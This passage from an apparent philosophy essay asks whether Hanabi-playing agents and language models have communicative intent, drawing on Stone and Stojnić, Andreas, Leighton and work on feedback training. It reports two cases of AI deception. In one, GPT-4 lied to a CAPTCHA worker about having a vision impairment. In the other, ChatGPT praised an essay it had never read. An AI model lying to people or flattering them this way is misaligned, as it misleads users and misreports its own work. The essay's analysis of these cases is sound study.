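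This view is hard to apply to the literal content of a Hanabi hint, because the rules already determine which convention governs it, and "red" identifies the red cards whatever the player has in mind. The view is more plausible for what the hint implies. "Red" could be a request to play a card or a warning to keep it, and if the agent has no intention, Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that the hint means neither. A defender of the agent could reply that the agent's policy and its partner's response together determine which one the hint means.

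**One option is to reject the third claim.** Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, whose work Stone and Stojnić discuss, hold that ChatGPT is a full linguistic agent with beliefs and desires. They rely heavily on how observers make sense of its behaviour by attributing such states to it. Hanabi is a reason to be cautious about this, because some people mistook even Liang, Proft and colleagues' entropy-minimising agent for a human.

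Stone and Stojnić themselves reject the second claim. They argue that an utterance is meaningful if it uses conventional expressions with the right history and fits into a coherent exchange. Slips of the tongue support this. Someone who intends to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats", has said something false, even though he didn't intend to use that word.

On this view, a language model can use English words because it learned them from people who used them, just as a chess program can make real chess moves without intending to follow the rules. Stone and Stojnić leave aside whether the model *means* anything by its words.

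Stone and Stojnić's account easily covers the literal meaning of a Hanabi hint. Even a random agent that says "red" has given a real hint with its usual content. If a program follows the H-Group's conventions, its hint could presumably also have the conventional meaning "play this card". The account is harder to apply to a code that agents developed through self-play, which has no history in any community beyond those agents. It also doesn't settle whether an agent gave a hint in order to get the card played, because Stone and Stojnić deliberately separate that question from meaning.

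Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, asks instead what a model learns about the people who wrote its training text. In a small experiment, he invented an encyclopedia with three types of writer. Type A writers believed one set of statements, type B writers believed another, and type O writers believed both, including the contradictions between them. He trained a network on 10,000 articles without labeling who wrote each one.

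Halfway through an article, the network's internal activity revealed the author's type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average state for type A articles, 89% of its samples were type A statements and the rest were type O. The network had learned to infer a property of the author and use it to continue the text. But the network as a whole had no consistent beliefs, so Andreas says it is clearly not an agent with communicative intent.

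He finds a similar pattern in a network that other researchers trained on 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its units tracked whether a review was positive or negative, and predicted unseen ratings with 92% accuracy. Setting that unit high or low controlled the tone of the text the network generated. Using more recent probes, Kwon also found that models represent a person's intent, although they didn't always act on it.

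The nearest equivalent in Hanabi to Andreas's language models is an agent that imitates people. A network trained on thousands of players' moves has to represent, at least roughly, what kind of player it is imitating. Self-play agents, by contrast, have one goal and a fairly stable way of pursuing it, so they fit Andreas's description of an agent better than his language models do, even though they know almost nothing about the world.

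A middle position allows language models a limited analogue of communicative intent. Human intentions are fairly stable, fit with a person's other beliefs and plans, and often serve larger goals, as when a lecturer explains an objection to teach a course. A language model's apparent aims can change completely with the prompt, but it can form smaller goals while carrying out an assigned task. In a safety test that OpenAI reported in 2023, GPT-4 needed a worker to solve a CAPTCHA. When the worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 wrote in its private reasoning that it should make up an excuse, then told the worker that it had a vision impairment.

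This is only an anecdote, but it looks like an attempt to change what a particular person believed. By the same reasoning, a Hanabi agent also has a limited analogue of intent. Its goal is more stable than a chatbot's, since no prompt can persuade it to play badly, but much narrower, since it gets Bob to play a red 2 only to win the game.

Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, denies that language models perform speech acts as responsible speakers, but thinks they still take part in language. He points out that Grice's conditions fit some ordinary speech badly. A two-year-old who points at a cookie and says "want" communicates without intending anyone to recognise an intention.

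Leighton distinguishes responding to norms from owning them. A language model responds to norms when it adjusts a claim after a correction, but it can't commit to the claim and be answerable for it. A Hanabi agent responds to norms in a more limited way when it changes its estimate of a card after a second hint. It can't apologise for a misleading hint or promise to do better, and if its policy is fixed, it will mislead the same partner in the same way next time.

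### Does training on feedback matter?

Chatbots learn from more than text. In a common method, people rate possible answers, a "reward model" learns to predict those ratings, and training then adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Bender and Koller's argument, as they stated it, doesn't cover chatbots trained this way, because the ratings contain information that isn't in the text. Some philosophers go further and argue that such feedback can connect a model's words to the world by giving it a standard other than resemblance to human writing.

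Stone and Stojnić doubt that feedback produces Gricean intentions. The reward model scores pieces of text and needn't favour any particular message. Its scores reflect the combined preferences of paid raters, not the beliefs of the person now using the chatbot. Choosing a high-scoring answer also doesn't commit the chatbot to a goal in the way that forming an intention commits a person.

Much of this also applies to Hanabi agents. They maximise a reward, and most work out their next move from scratch each turn. But their reward is different, because Alice's hint earns a reward only if Bob does something useful with it. Whether his play succeeds depends on the real cards, so she can't earn a point by giving him a hint that he merely likes.

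A chatbot trained on human ratings can score well by pleasing its raters. Stone and Stojnić discuss a conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg sent ChatGPT a link to one of her essays, and it called the essay "a stunning piece" without having retrieved the text. They suggest that training on ratings encouraged this reply. If so, the reply may well have been chosen for its effect on a reader, but that effect was approval, not an accurate belief about the essay.

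The key factor is therefore what the feedback rewards. Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025) describe a method closer to Hanabi, in which a language model earns a reward when it successfully conveys information to a listener. They measured success through question answering, and found that realistic limits on the communication channel changed the speaker's behaviour in interpretable ways. A chatbot trained like this would more plausibly meet the effect standard than one trained only on ratings, because its reward would depend on what the listener had learned.
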